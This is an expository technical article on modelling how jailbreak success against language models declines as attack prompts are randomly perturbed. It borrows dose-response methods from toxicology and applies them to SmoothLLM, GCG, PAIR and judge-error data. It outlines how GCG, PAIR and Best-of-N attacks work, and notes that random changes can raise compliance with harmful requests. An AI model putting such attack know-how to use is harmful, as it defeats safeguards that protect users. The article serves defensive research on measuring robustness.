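# Fitting dose-response curves to jailbreak success under random input perturbation

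## What is measured when a jailbreak prompt is randomly perturbed?

Developers train large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful content. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer from such a model despite this training. With many jailbreaks, randomly changing a few characters often makes the model refuse again, and changing more characters makes it refuse more often. Toxicologists have studied a similar relationship, between the dose of a poison and its effect, since at least the 1930s, and have well-tested statistical methods for estimating it. Whether those methods can also describe how a jailbreak's success declines, and how far to trust a safety guarantee based on the result, depends first on what a perturbation experiment counts.

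An attack prompt is written or optimised to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The perturbation experiments mainly use two methods to produce these prompts. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) appends an optimised string of characters, usually gibberish, to the request. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) rewords the request in ordinary language. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, use this difference to explain why PAIR prompts withstand random changes better: a GCG string has to be right character by character, while the meaning of a reworded request survives a few typos.

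### The judge and the attack success rate

Someone or something has to decide whether a response is harmful. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, write this judge as a function JB, which takes a response and returns 1 if the response is objectionable and 0 if it is not. The attack success rate (ASR) of a set of n attack prompts is the average verdict:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ JB(response to prompt j)

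For GCG, Robey and colleagues kept the kind of judge that takes the least compute, a list of stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A response that contained none of them counted as a jailbreak. For PAIR they used Llama Guard, a trained classifier. Comparing their GCG and PAIR results therefore also means comparing two different judges.

The keyword rule can be wrong because a response can avoid every refusal phrase and still contain nothing harmful, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Newer judges also err. Mu tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. On the first set, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks. On the second set, which left out plain refusals,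 the JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes.

False positives matter more as real successes become rarer. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of true successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then

measured ASR = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If f is JADES's 5.8% and we assume, for illustration, a true success rate of 1% and a judge that misses no successes, the measured ASR is 6.7%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are mistakes. The curve would flatten out near 6% even if stronger perturbation stopped every attack. Some of the curve's floor, the success rate that remains however strong the perturbation becomes, may therefore come from the judge's errors. Kumarappan and Mehrotra concede that the residual success in their own data varied with how the judge responded to each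 model's outputs.

The value of f varies because a judge's error rate depends on the responses it reads. Robey and colleagues recorded success rates below 1% at some perturbation strengths with the crude keyword judge, so it cannot have wrongly counted much more than 1% of those responses as successes. By contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them close to chance. One of the four, the HarmBench classifier, was right 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set but as little as 45% of the time on responses from Llama 3.1 8B.

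Much of that gap probably comes from selection. *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed its human annotators only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and its comparison then used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, so easy refusals were excluded. The near-chance figure is therefore a poor guide to how judges perform overall. It is still a reason for caution about the tail of the curve, where few attacks succeed and data are scarce, because every success recorded there is a response that some judge has flagged.

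### Three ways of changing a prompt

Robey and colleagues define three random perturbations. A percentage q sets the strength: in a prompt of m characters, the perturbation involves M = q × m of them, rounded down. New characters come at random from an alphabet of 100, made up of digits, letters, punctuation and other symbols. Applied at q = 25% to the harmless 16-character phrase "water the plants", the three might give these (invented) results:

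- Insert adds a random character after each of M randomly chosen characters: `wa%ter tJhe pl8antks`.
- Swap replaces M randomly chosen characters: `wQter #he p4anzs`.
- Patch replaces M consecutive characters, starting at a random place: `water x!R2plants`.

Perturbation strength can also be measured by k, the number of characters changed in the suffix, which is the string the attacker appended. Because k is a Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ, it suits swaps and patches but not insertions, which lengthen the string. It also suits GCG better than PAIR, because PAIR rewords the request instead of adding a separate suffix, so the experimenter has to choose which characters to count.

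The measure q is the share of the whole prompt that is perturbed, since the defender does not know where a suffix begins or whether there is one. The measure k is closer to what disables a GCG attack, but q does not convert neatly into k. The GCG prompts that Robey and colleagues made for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 96 were suffix. The following figures are calculated from those averages and are not in their paper. At q = 10%, a swap replaces 16 characters of the prompt. On average about nine of them fall in the suffix, usually between seven and eleven, and the chance that all 16 miss it is less than one in a million. A patch of 16 characters has 153 possible positions. In 57 of them (37%), it lies wholly within the request and leaves the suffix untouched, and in 81 (53%), it lies wholly within the suffix and overwrites 16 characters.

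The same q can produce very different values of k, so a curve plotted against q combines results for different values of k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that patching lowers attack success more slowly than swapping partly because some patches miss.

### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues built a defence called SmoothLLM on this fragility. It wraps around an existing model and needs no retraining. SmoothLLM makes N copies of each incoming prompt (typically 20 or fewer), perturbs each copy independently, sends them all to the model and has a judge score every response. If the judge counts more than half of the responses as jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of those jailbroken responses to the user, chosen at random. Otherwise, it returns a randomly chosen response that was not jailbroken.

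A randomly perturbed jailbreak prompt has two success rates, one for a single perturbed copy and one for the defended model after the vote. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of ten copies has an independent 20% chance of jailbreaking the model. The attack wins the vote if six or more copies succeed, which happens only 0.6% of the time. If the chance per copy is 60%, the attack wins 63% of the time, so voting helps only when the rate per copy is low. The dose-response curve describes the rate for a single copy. A similar calculation converts that rate into the defence success probability (DSP), the probability that a given prompt does not jailbreak the defended model, so an error in the curve also affects the guarantee.

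The judge also introduces errors here, and more of them as q grows. At q = 20%, Robey and colleagues found Llama 2 replying that a prompt did not make sense. They say that such prompts have passed the "incoherency threshold". The reply is harmless, but the keyword judge counted it as a jailbreak because it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. With four copies or fewer, some of their measured success rates were higher at q = 20% than at lower q. This complicates curve fitting because most standard dose-response models assume that the response moves in only one direction as the dose rises, and the judge's errors can make the measured success rate fall and then rise again.

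### The insecticide trial

Finney and Stevens, in *A Table for the Calculation of Working Probits and Weights*, describe the standard experiment, in which researchers expose batches of insects to several doses of an insecticide, record the proportion killed at each dose, and estimate the dose that the average insect can withstand. A yes-or-no outcome like an insect's death, recorded for each subject at a given dose, is called a quantal response. The method also applies to stimuli other than poisons. Finney and Stevens list the detonation of explosives among its uses, and *Quantal Response Analysis Functions*, the guide to the qra statistics package, uses fruit flies in cold storage as its example, with time in storage as the dose.

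*Methods of estimating the LD 50 in quantal response data* describes each animal as having an "individual tolerance", a dose below which it does not respond and above which it does. Tolerances vary across the population, and the median of this tolerance distribution is the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. The expected share killed at dose d is F(d), the share of the population with a tolerance below d, so the curve of the expected share killed against dose is the cumulative tolerance distribution.

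Bliss (1935) works backward from the fraction killed to the position of the dose on the susceptibility distribution. Suppose a known concentration of fumigant kills 38 of 40 beetles, or 95%. If susceptibility is normally distributed, that concentration lies about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, because 95% of the area under the curve is below that point. Repeating this at other concentrations tests the assumption of normality, because the points should fall on a straight line if it holds.

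Robey and colleagues make almost the same assumption about GCG. They call a suffix "k-unstable" if the attack fails whenever k or more of its characters change and succeeds otherwise, so k is an individual tolerance. If every attack prompt had one, the ASR at a given perturbation strength would be the share of prompts whose tolerance exceeds that strength, or 1 − F.

| Insecticide trial | Perturbation experiment |
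|---|---|
| Dose | Perturbation strength (k or q) |
| Subject: an insect | An attack prompt |
| Response: death | Neutralisation: the attack prompt no longer succeeds after perturbation |
| Survivor | An attack that still works |
| Tolerance | The strength at which a given attack stops working |
| Rule for scoring an insect as dead | The judge |

Entomologists also have to decide how to count intermediate outcomes. In a trial on whiteflies, *Susceptibility of Bemisia tabaci MEAM1*, observers recorded each insect as live, moribund or dead, prodded the doubtful ones, and counted only the dead as having responded. A model response that half complies with a harmful request is a similar intermediate case. Mu counts partial successes as successes; a stricter rule would give a lower curve from the same responses.

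Some insects die without any insecticide, and some attack prompts fail without any perturbation. The mosquito trial *Determination of the preliminary discriminating concentration of broflanilide against malaria vector mosquito* corrects for such deaths with Abbott's formula:

corrected mortality = (observed − control) / (100 − control) × 100

where both figures are percentages and the control insects receive no insecticide. Put into the terms of the table, the formula reduces to 1 − ASR(k)/ASR(0), the proportion of initially working attacks that the perturbation stopped. The correction can be large. GCG suffixes succeeded against unperturbed Llama 2 only about 51% of the time in the experiments by Robey and colleagues. If some perturbation brought that down to 10.2% (an invented figure), nearly 90% of the prompts would be failing, but the perturbation would have neutralised only 80% of those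 that worked.

### Where the correspondence fails

Researchers can test an attack prompt thousands of times at every perturbation strength k, with fresh random characters each time. The prompt may well succeed on some runs and fail on others at the same k, since much depends on which characters change. It therefore has a probability of succeeding at each strength, whereas the toxicologist's model gives each animal a single fixed threshold. An insect usually goes through a trial only once, so if it dies at some dose, nobody can find out whether it would have died at half that dose or might have survived on another day. Repeated runs let researchers tell whether an ASR of 20% means that one prompt in five always works or that every prompt works one time in five, which a toxicologist's data could not show.

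Attackers can also use repetition. Best-of-N, an attack examined in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, submits up to 10,000 randomly perturbed copies of a harmful request and keeps a response that its judge flags. If one copy in a thousand worked, and the copies were independent, 10,000 tries would almost certainly include a success. A survival rate that would be negligible in a field of insects may therefore matter here. However, many of the successes credited to Best-of-N are judge errors. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after correction for false positives.

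The prompts being tested are also less independent of one another than insects from a well-mixed laboratory colony. Robey and colleagues note that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, the dataset behind their GCG prompts, ask for almost exactly the same thing. Near-duplicates tend to succeed or fail together, which can make the counts vary more than they would if the trials were independent and shared one probability. A fit that ignores this overdispersion will give too narrow a margin of error.

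The most important difference from chemical safety is which end of the dose-response curve is dangerous. Chemical regulators worry about the few people harmed by a very small dose, whereas in a perturbation experiment the response is the wanted outcome and the harm comes from the few attacks that still work at a high dose. Pest control is a closer model in this respect, because the survivors of a strong dose are the problem there too. The mosquito trial estimated the concentration that kills 99% of a susceptible strain, but its nine laboratories disagreed even though they used the same strain and protocol. The lowest concentration that killed every mosquito was 0.781 micrograms per bottle at three sites and twice that at another, and one laboratory did not kill them all at any concentration it tested.

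A defender can't simply raise the dose to eliminate the tail, because the defense also perturbs ordinary users' prompts. Patch perturbation at q = 5%, with 20 copies, lowered Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%. The highest doses are still useful for calibrating the judge. Swap perturbation at q = 100% leaves practically nothing of the original request, so any success recorded there is a false positive. Testing a batch of fully scrambled prompts would therefore measure the judge's contribution to the floor at that strength, much as untreated insects are used to measure the background death rate.

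## How does jailbreak success change as the perturbation gets stronger?

The first measurements come from the SmoothLLM experiments, in which Robey and colleagues ran GCG against two open models, Vicuna (13 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion), and perturbed the resulting prompts at strengths of q = 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Without perturbation, the attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2. A strength of 5% halved the success rate on both models, and swap perturbation with more than six copies per prompt reduced it to below 1% on both.

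Those success rates were measured after a vote across the copies, but fitting a dose-response curve requires single-copy rates. The paper's main chart is even less suitable because, for each model, it shows only the lowest success rate among the 30 combinations of perturbation strength and number of copies that Robey and colleagues tried.

Another chart in the SmoothLLM paper shows GCG's success falling as q rises. It looks like a single-copy curve, but an appendix explains that it comes from running SmoothLLM with two to ten copies. The paper reports that some of the rates are below 1% at q = 10%, although the text says this of insertions and patches and the caption says it of swaps. In either case, these can't be single-copy rates, because the paper's two-copy results at the same strength are too high for a single-copy rate below 1%.

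An attack wins a two-copy vote only if it succeeds on both copies. At q = 10% on Llama 2, the attack still won this vote 2.8% of the time with insertions and 3.1% with swaps, so its success rates on a single copy must be at least that high, apart from sampling error.

The two-copy results also set an upper limit on the single-copy success rate. If a prompt's perturbed copies each succeed with probability p, the prompt succeeds in a two-copy vote with probability p². If p were the same for all prompts, the single-copy rate would be the square root of the two-copy rate. If p varies between prompts, the single-copy rate is lower, and it would equal the two-copy rate if every prompt either always survived perturbation or never did. The last column below shows the upper limit, which is calculated here and is not in the paper.

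| Model and perturbation (q = 10%) | ASR without perturbation | ASR with two copies | Possible ASR for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, insert | 98.0% | 19.1% | 19–44% |
| Vicuna, swap | 98.0% | 13.9% | 14–37% |
| Vicuna, patch | 98.0% | 39.8% | 40–63% |
| Llama 2, insert | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3–17% |
| Llama 2, swap | 52.0% | 3.1% | 3–18% |
| Llama 2, patch | 52.0% | 11.0% | 11–33% |

When random swaps change a tenth of the prompt, at least one in seven copies still works against Vicuna. The ranges are too wide to show much about the shape of the decline, and they cover only one perturbation strength.

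### Success against the number of changed characters

Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured the decline more directly, using k, the number of changed characters, as the strength. They took 500 harmful requests, produced attack prompts with both GCG and PAIR, and tested them on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using swaps and patches. That makes eight combinations of model, attack and perturbation. To each they fitted an exponential decay, on the reasoning that every changed character might have the same chance of breaking the attack:

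ASR(k) = a × e^(−bk) + c

Here c is the floor, a is the height of the curve above that floor at k = 0, and b sets how quickly it falls. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted values were:

- Swap: a = 0.292, b = 0.376, c = 0.013
- Patch: a = 0.165, b = 0.112, c = 0.043

The formula then gives these success rates:

| Characters changed (k) | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 21.4% | 19.0% |
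| 2 | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| Very large | 1.3% | 4.3% |

The part of the success rate above the floor halves about every two characters with swaps and about every six with patches. The floors differ more than they seem to, because the patch curve also starts lower. Abbott's correction, which counts only attacks that initially worked, implies that swaps eventually neutralise 96% of those attacks and patches only 79%.

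### How far to trust the fitted values

The two curves start almost ten percentage points apart, although they should start at the same place because the prompts are unchanged at k = 0. With 500 prompts, chance would not usually produce a gap that large. Perhaps the two sets of runs differed in some other way, or the exponential fits badly at very small k. Both starting points are also well below the 51% that Robey and colleagues measured for GCG on the same size of Llama 2. If the true starting rate was that high here too, much of the drop must happen within the first character or two, and the formula doesn't capture it.

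The studies' results also differ on which model is easier to attack. Robey and colleagues found GCG almost twice as successful on Vicuna as on Llama 2, whereas Kumarappan and Mehrotra report that initial success was generally lower on Vicuna. Kumarappan and Mehrotra used a smaller Vicuna, which may explain some of the difference. It would still be unwise to treat a + c as a measurement of the unperturbed attack's success.

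The share of the initial success that remains is a better basis for comparing the studies. At q = 10%, swaps change about nine characters of an average Llama 2 suffix, though the number varies from copy to copy. Averaged over that variation, the swap curve gives a success rate of about 2.5%, or 8% of its starting value. The two-copy results from Robey and colleagues put the remaining share between 6% and 34%. For a patch of 16 characters, the fitted curve leaves 34% of the initial success, compared with a range of 21% to 64%. The two studies are therefore compatible, but this is weak evidence that they agree because the ranges are so wide.

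In the patch curve, k may be the width of the patch rather than the number of suffix characters it changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe perturbing the suffix, but they also say that some patches land outside it. Those misses could account for most of the surviving attacks. Using the average lengths from the SmoothLLM experiments (a 168-character prompt, including a 96-character suffix), a ten-character patch placed at random misses the suffix 40% of the time. If every miss left the attack intact and every hit stopped it, success would fall from 20.8% to 8.2%, close to the fitted curve's 9.6%. On this reading, the slow decline reflects where the patches land more than how much damage a suffix can tolerate, and a defender would get a different curve from prompts with a longer request or a shorter suffix.

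Kumarappan and Mehrotra report an R² above 0.9 for all their fits. R² is the share of the variation in the measured rates that a curve accounts for. Most of that variation comes from the steep early part of the decline, so a high R² is weak evidence that a curve fits the tail. For example, suppose 20 invented data points lie exactly on the swap curve, at k = 1 to k = 20. If the floor is deleted from the formula, the altered curve still has an R² of about 0.94 on those points, even though it predicts almost no successful attacks at k = 20, where the invented success rate is 1.3%.

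The number of prompts also limits how precisely we can estimate the tail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra use Agresti–Coull confidence intervals, which add roughly two successes and two failures to the counts to make the interval more reliable when successes are rare. If 7 of 500 prompts still worked at some high k (1.4%, close to the swap floor), the 95% interval would run from 0.6% to 2.9%. A fit that uses several such points can locate the floor more precisely, but only if the curve is flat there and the 500 prompts are independent. Near-duplicate requests make independence doubtful.

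### GCG and PAIR

Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's (a smaller b) and levelled off at a higher value (a larger c). This fits their explanation that typos do less harm to a reworded request than to a gibberish suffix.

The SmoothLLM experiments support this at a single strength. Robey and colleagues ran both attacks on JBB-Behaviors, a dataset that comes with a standard judge, which removes the problem of GCG and PAIR having different judges. They used ten copies and q = 5%:

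| Model | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, defended | GCG, undefended | GCG, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 58% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0% |

On Vicuna, the defence stopped nearly all the GCG prompts that had worked but fewer than half of the PAIR prompts. The vote exaggerates this difference. If all prompts in a batch had the same chance of success per copy, PAIR's 47% success rate under the defence would correspond to about 54% per copy, and GCG's 1% to about 22%. The single-copy curves for the two attacks could therefore be much closer together at this strength than the success rates under the defence are. These conversions are inexact because prompts differ in their chance of success.

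PAIR's resistance also depends on the model. Under 5% perturbation, it kept half of its success rate on GPT-4 but only about a sixth on GPT-3.5, so no single curve describes it on both. The Llama 2 results and the GCG results on GPT-4 contain too few successes to compare. In a second table with the same settings, Robey and colleagues report the defended GCG rate on GPT-4 as 3% instead of 0%, and 3% is higher than the undefended rate. A handful of responses can evidently change these rates by as much as the effect one might want to measure.

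All of these curves come from Llama 2 and Vicuna, which date from 2023. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they warn that their fitted values may not hold for other combinations of model and attack. There is no obvious way to predict how b and c would change in a newer model. Better safety training might make it refuse more of the damaged prompts, but a better ability to read garbled text might also let it recover more PAIR prompts.

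Newer defences do not always measure perturbation strength on the same scale. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) measures it by how many tokens change and how far each one moves in the model's embedding space. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model processes, and an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Changing one character can replace a common word with several unfamiliar fragments, so a given k has no fixed equivalent on that scale. Results from such a method therefore can't be used directly to extend the curves above to newer models.

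### When success rises with strength

So far, the curves have all gone down as the perturbation gets stronger. In some of the SmoothLLM results, though, measured success rose again at q = 20% because the keyword judge made mistakes on incoherent prompts.

Robey and colleagues saw this mainly with four copies or fewer, and the voting rule explains why. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge wrongly flags the replies to 20% of heavily perturbed copies and no copy produces anything harmful. The judge would then record a successful attack 20% of the time in a single-copy experiment, 4% with two copies, 2.7% with four and 0.6% with ten. Adding copies lowers the false success rate, but the judge still misjudges individual replies just as often.

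For a defence, it is sensible advice to keep the perturbation strength q low enough that the prompt still makes sense. But an experimenter who wants to measure the tail of the curve has to use higher values, and needs a judge that can distinguish confused responses from compliant ones.

Even with a perfect judge, heavy perturbation would change what the curve measures. A harmless reply can mean that the jailbreak stopped working and the model refused a request it understood, or that the model no longer understood the request. Both count as neutralisation, but they may happen at different strengths. Changing a few characters may break a GCG suffix while leaving the request legible. With PAIR, most of the decline may come only when the text becomes hard to read, and perturbation that strong would also degrade ordinary users' prompts. A curve that combines the two effects could fall, level off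 and fall again, and an experimenter who stopped at the plateau would mistake it for the floor. Recording refusals and confused replies separately would show whether this happens.

Success can also rise for reasons unrelated to the judge. *STOCHASTIC MONKEYS AT PLAY* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that random changes to a plainly worded harmful request can make a model more likely to comply. A model refuses most such requests when they are unchanged, so their success rate has much more room to rise than to fall. The reverse is true of working GCG prompts, because they already succeed before they are perturbed.

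About half of the GCG prompts failed against Llama 2 without perturbation, and perturbation might make a few of those succeed while it stops other prompts from working. The change in ASR shows only the net effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 100 prompts work at first, and that after perturbation 10 of those still work along with 5 that had previously failed. The ASR falls from 50% to 15%, so Abbott's correction gives 70% neutralised, although 40 of the 50 prompts that first worked, or 80%, have stopped working. Insecticide trials avoid this problem if, as the correction assumes, the poison never saves an insect that would have died untreated. Perturbation experiments can avoid it by keeping each prompt's results at every strength as well as the totals.

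Toxicologists use the term hormesis for a response that goes in opposite directions at low and high doses, as when a small amount of a harmful substance seems to benefit an organism. They have long disagreed about how common it is and whether regulators should allow for it. Jailbreak success would follow the same pattern if a light perturbation helped an attack and a heavier one stopped it. The rise in the SmoothLLM results doesn't fit this pattern, because it comes at the high end of the scale and reflects a scoring mistake.

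The distinction matters when someone fits a curve that can only go down. Consider these invented success rates, with a judge's error at the end:

| q | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 50% | 20% | 8% | 4% | 9% |

An exponential with a floor, fitted by least squares to the first four points, levels off at about 1%. Adding the fifth point raises the floor to about 5.5%, which is higher than the rate measured at q = 15%. The formula cannot represent a rise, so the judge's mistakes are absorbed into the floor, where they look like attacks that no amount of perturbation can stop. The problem is not apparent from R², which is still above 0.98, but plotting the points beside the curve would show that the fit is too high at 15% and too low at 20%.

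That error makes the defence look worse than it is, but a real rise in jailbreak success at low strength can make it look better if the fitted curve isn't allowed to rise. Suppose a set of requests succeeds 2% of the time unperturbed, 8% under light perturbation, 5% under moderate and 3% under heavy. The closest curve that never rises, weighting each point equally, gives 5%, 5%, 5% and 3%. A defender relying on it would conclude that light perturbation made no difference, when it made the requests four times as likely to succeed.

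## Which curve should be fitted: probit, logit or exponential decay?

The choice of formula limits the shapes a fitted curve can take, so it is also an assumption about how attacks fail. Each standard curve in toxicology follows from an assumption about tolerances, and so does the exponential decay that Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted. In an idealised case where every attack works before perturbation and the judge makes no mistakes, the ASR at strength k is 1 − F(k), the share of attack prompts whose tolerance is greater than k.

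### Normal and logistic tolerances

Suppose tolerances follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

ASR(k) = Φ((μ − k)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides leaves (μ − k)/σ, a straight line in k with slope −1/σ. This is the probit model. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, measured the line in "probits", which are standard deviations with five added to avoid negative numbers. Modern software leaves out the five. The idea is older than its use in toxicology: Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, traces it to Gustav Fechner, who suggested it in 1860 for experiments in which people judged which of two weights was heavier.

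The logit model uses the logistic distribution instead, which has a similar bell shape but heavier tails. With median μ and scale s,

ASR(k) = 1 / (1 + e^((k − μ)/s))

In the logit model, the log odds, ln(ASR/(1 − ASR)), fall in a straight line with slope −1/s. *The early origins of the logit model* (Cramer, 2003) credits Joseph Berkson with introducing the logistic function to bioassay, the measurement of a substance's potency by its effect on living things. Berkson's *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay* (1944) compared the logistic and probit models on seven published examples and found that the logistic curve fitted somewhat better. Finney saw no reason to think the logistic curve was closer to the truth, and thought the two could be told apart only with a very large data set. In jailbreak research, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik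 et al., 2025) fits the same kind of curve to attack success against the capability gap between the attacking and target models.

An invented experiment shows how the two models compare. In it, 100 of 200 attack prompts still work with four characters changed, and 20 of another 200 still work with eight changed.

| | k = 4 | k = 8 | Slope per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 50% | 10% | |
| Log odds (logit) | 0 | −2.197 | −0.55 |
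| Inverse normal (probit) | 0 | −1.282 | −0.32 |

The slopes differ mainly because the two scales have different units. In characters, both models give a median tolerance of 4, with a standard deviation of 3.1 for the probit and 3.3 for the logit. At k = 6, the probit curve gives a success rate of 26.1% and the logit curve 25.0%. Even if the other two points were known exactly, making that gap twice the standard error would take about 6,500 prompts at k = 6. An automated experiment could do that many runs, but repeated runs of the same few hundred prompts provide less information than new prompts would.

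### Dose or log dose?

Toxicologists usually fit these curves to the logarithm of the dose. Finney explains that a few insects often have extremely high tolerances, which gives the distribution a long right tail, and that taking logarithms can make it roughly normal. Bliss found that the transformed mortality data nearly always curved when plotted against the dose itself. Using log dose straightened the line in most cases. Bliss looked for a biological explanation for this, but Finney thought simpler analysis was reason enough to use the log scale.

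When the dose is the number of changed characters, k, the choice between fitting to k and fitting to log k matters most at k = 0. Fitted to k, both curves in the example give a success rate of 90% there. This implies that a tenth of the prompts have negative tolerances, which makes sense only if those prompts fail without any perturbation. Fitted to log k, the curve has to start at 100%, because log k goes to minus infinity as k approaches 0, so the experimenter must allow for initial failures separately.

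The log scale also treats an increase from four changed characters to eight as equal to an increase from one to two. If each changed character is a separate chance to break the attack, a linear scale in k seems more natural.

### One hit or several?

To justify their exponential curve, Kumarappan and Mehrotra suppose that each change has an independent probability p of altering a critical character, and that one such hit stops the attack. An attack then survives k changes only if all of them miss:

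ASR(k) = (1 − p)^k = e^(−bk), where b = −ln(1 − p)

Toxicologists call exponential decay the one-hit model. It doesn't require prompts to differ, because the number of changes needed to hit something critical is random. The average curve would be the same if each prompt had a fixed tolerance and those tolerances were exponentially distributed across prompts.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's own fit for GCG on Llama 2 seems to conflict with their claim that attack suffixes often depend on a small subset of critical characters. With swaps, b = 0.376 implies p = 0.31, or about 30 critical characters in a 96-character suffix, the average length in the SmoothLLM experiments. That number is less surprising if the critical units are tokens, since changing any character in a token can alter it. Tokens might also help explain why patches work more slowly, because neighbouring characters often belong to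 the same token and a patch may change several characters in a token it has already broken. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite a 2019 paper on watermarks in neural networks as evidence that the formula holds more widely, but that is a rather different problem.

A pure exponential can't describe the invented experiment. Success falls from 50% at k = 4 to 10% at k = 8, a factor of five, so b is about 0.40. Extending the same curve back to k = 0 multiplies 50% by five, which gives an impossible success rate of 250%. The real curve would have to start flatter and steepen later. Microbiologists, who fit similar curves to the survival of heated bacteria, call the flat part a shoulder.

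A shoulder appears when one hit is not enough. If an attack fails only after two critical characters have changed, it survives k changes with probability

(1 − p)^k + k·p·(1 − p)^(k−1)

The first term is the chance of no hits and the second is the chance of exactly one. At k = 1 they add to 100%, because a single change cannot stop the attack. Suppose we choose p so that half the attacks survive four changes. The share that survives eight changes is then 25% if one hit is enough to stop an attack, 12% if it takes two, and 4% if it takes three. The invented result of 10% is closest to the two-hit model.

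Other mechanisms can produce the same shape. *A Focus on the Death Kinetics in Predictive Microbiology* (Bevilacqua, Speranza and colleagues, 2015) lists several for bacteria: injuries may have to accumulate before a cell dies, cells may repair themselves until the damage comes too fast, food may shield the cells, or cells may sit in clumps that count as alive until the last cell dies. Something similar to repair might give a PAIR prompt a shoulder, because a model can recover the intended words when there are only a few typos.

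Bevilacqua and colleagues also give a formula, from earlier work by Geeraerd and colleagues, that does not depend on the mechanism. With a shoulder of length L and no floor, it becomes

ASR(k) = e^(−bk) × e^(bL) / (1 + (e^(bL) − 1)·e^(−bk))

Well past the shoulder, this curve is an ordinary exponential delayed by L characters. With b = 0.52 and L = 3.7, it starts at 100% and passes through both points of the example. It is also equal to a logit curve divided by its value at k = 0, so an experimenter who fits "a logit" and one who fits "an exponential with a shoulder" may be using the same family of curves.

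### The weakest part of an attack

The complementary log-log model comes from a different assumption. Suppose an attack has many parts that all have to work, so that it fails as soon as the weakest one does. Its tolerance is then the smallest of many tolerances, and under fairly general conditions such minimums follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution. One distribution of this kind gives

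ASR(k) = exp(−e^(α + βk))

so that ln(−ln ASR) is a straight line in k. In the example its slope is +0.30, which is positive because this quantity rises as success falls. Unlike the probit and logit curves, this one is not symmetrical about its midpoint.

Replacing k with ln k gives the Weibull curve, exp(−e^α × k^β). It reduces to the one-hit exponential when β = 1. When β is above 1, the curve has a shoulder, and when β is below 1, it falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The example gives β = 1.7.

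All the curves below pass through the same two measured points, 50% at k = 4 and 10% at k = 8:

| Curve | k = 0 | k = 2 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit in k | 90% | 74% | 26% |
| Logit in k | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| Complementary log-log in k | 81% | 68% | 28% |
| Exponential | 250% | 112% | 22% |
| Exponential with shoulder | 100% | 79% | 24% |
| Weibull | 100% | 81% | 25% |

Excluding the impossible exponential, the curves differ by up to 19 percentage points at k = 0 and 13 at k = 2, but by only about four at k = 6. Tests with zero, one or two characters changed could therefore easily rule out some of the curves. They would not determine what happens beyond eight characters, where the curves differ by much larger factors.

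### What the floor stands for

Kumarappan and Mehrotra's full formula, a·e^(−bk) + c, also has an exact counterpart in microbiology. Bevilacqua and colleagues describe a "log-linear" model, in which the logarithm of the number of living cells falls in a straight line, and a version with a tail, in which some cells remain however long the treatment lasts. If N₀ is the initial number of cells and N_res the number that remain, then without a shoulder

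N(t) = (N₀ − N_res)·e^(−bt) + N_res

The floor c corresponds to N_res, and a to N₀ − N_res. Microbiologists disagree about why the remaining cells survive. The cells might be inherently tougher, have adapted to the treatment, be out of its reach, or have received a smaller dose. The same explanations are possible for attack prompts. A patch that misses the suffix delivers a smaller dose, while PAIR prompts are inherently tougher.

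A constant floor also implies that the resistant attacks never fail. The biphasic model is less strict:

ASR(k) = f₁·e^(−b₁k) + f₂·e^(−b₂k)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the shares of fragile and resistant attacks, and each group has its own rate of decline. Setting b₂ to zero turns the second term into a floor. If b₂ is small but positive, the resistant attacks eventually fail, but their decline may look like a floor in an experiment that stops at a moderate k.

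### Responses that need no dose

Abbott's correction for attacks that fail without perturbation follows from a simple rule, which Finney sets out. If a proportion C of insects would die anyway and the poison kills a proportion P of the rest, total mortality is

P′ = C + P·(1 − C)

Solving for P gives the correction. The rule holds only if the two causes of death are independent, which is doubtful for attack prompts. A prompt that barely works may be more likely both to fail without perturbation and to fail when one character changes.

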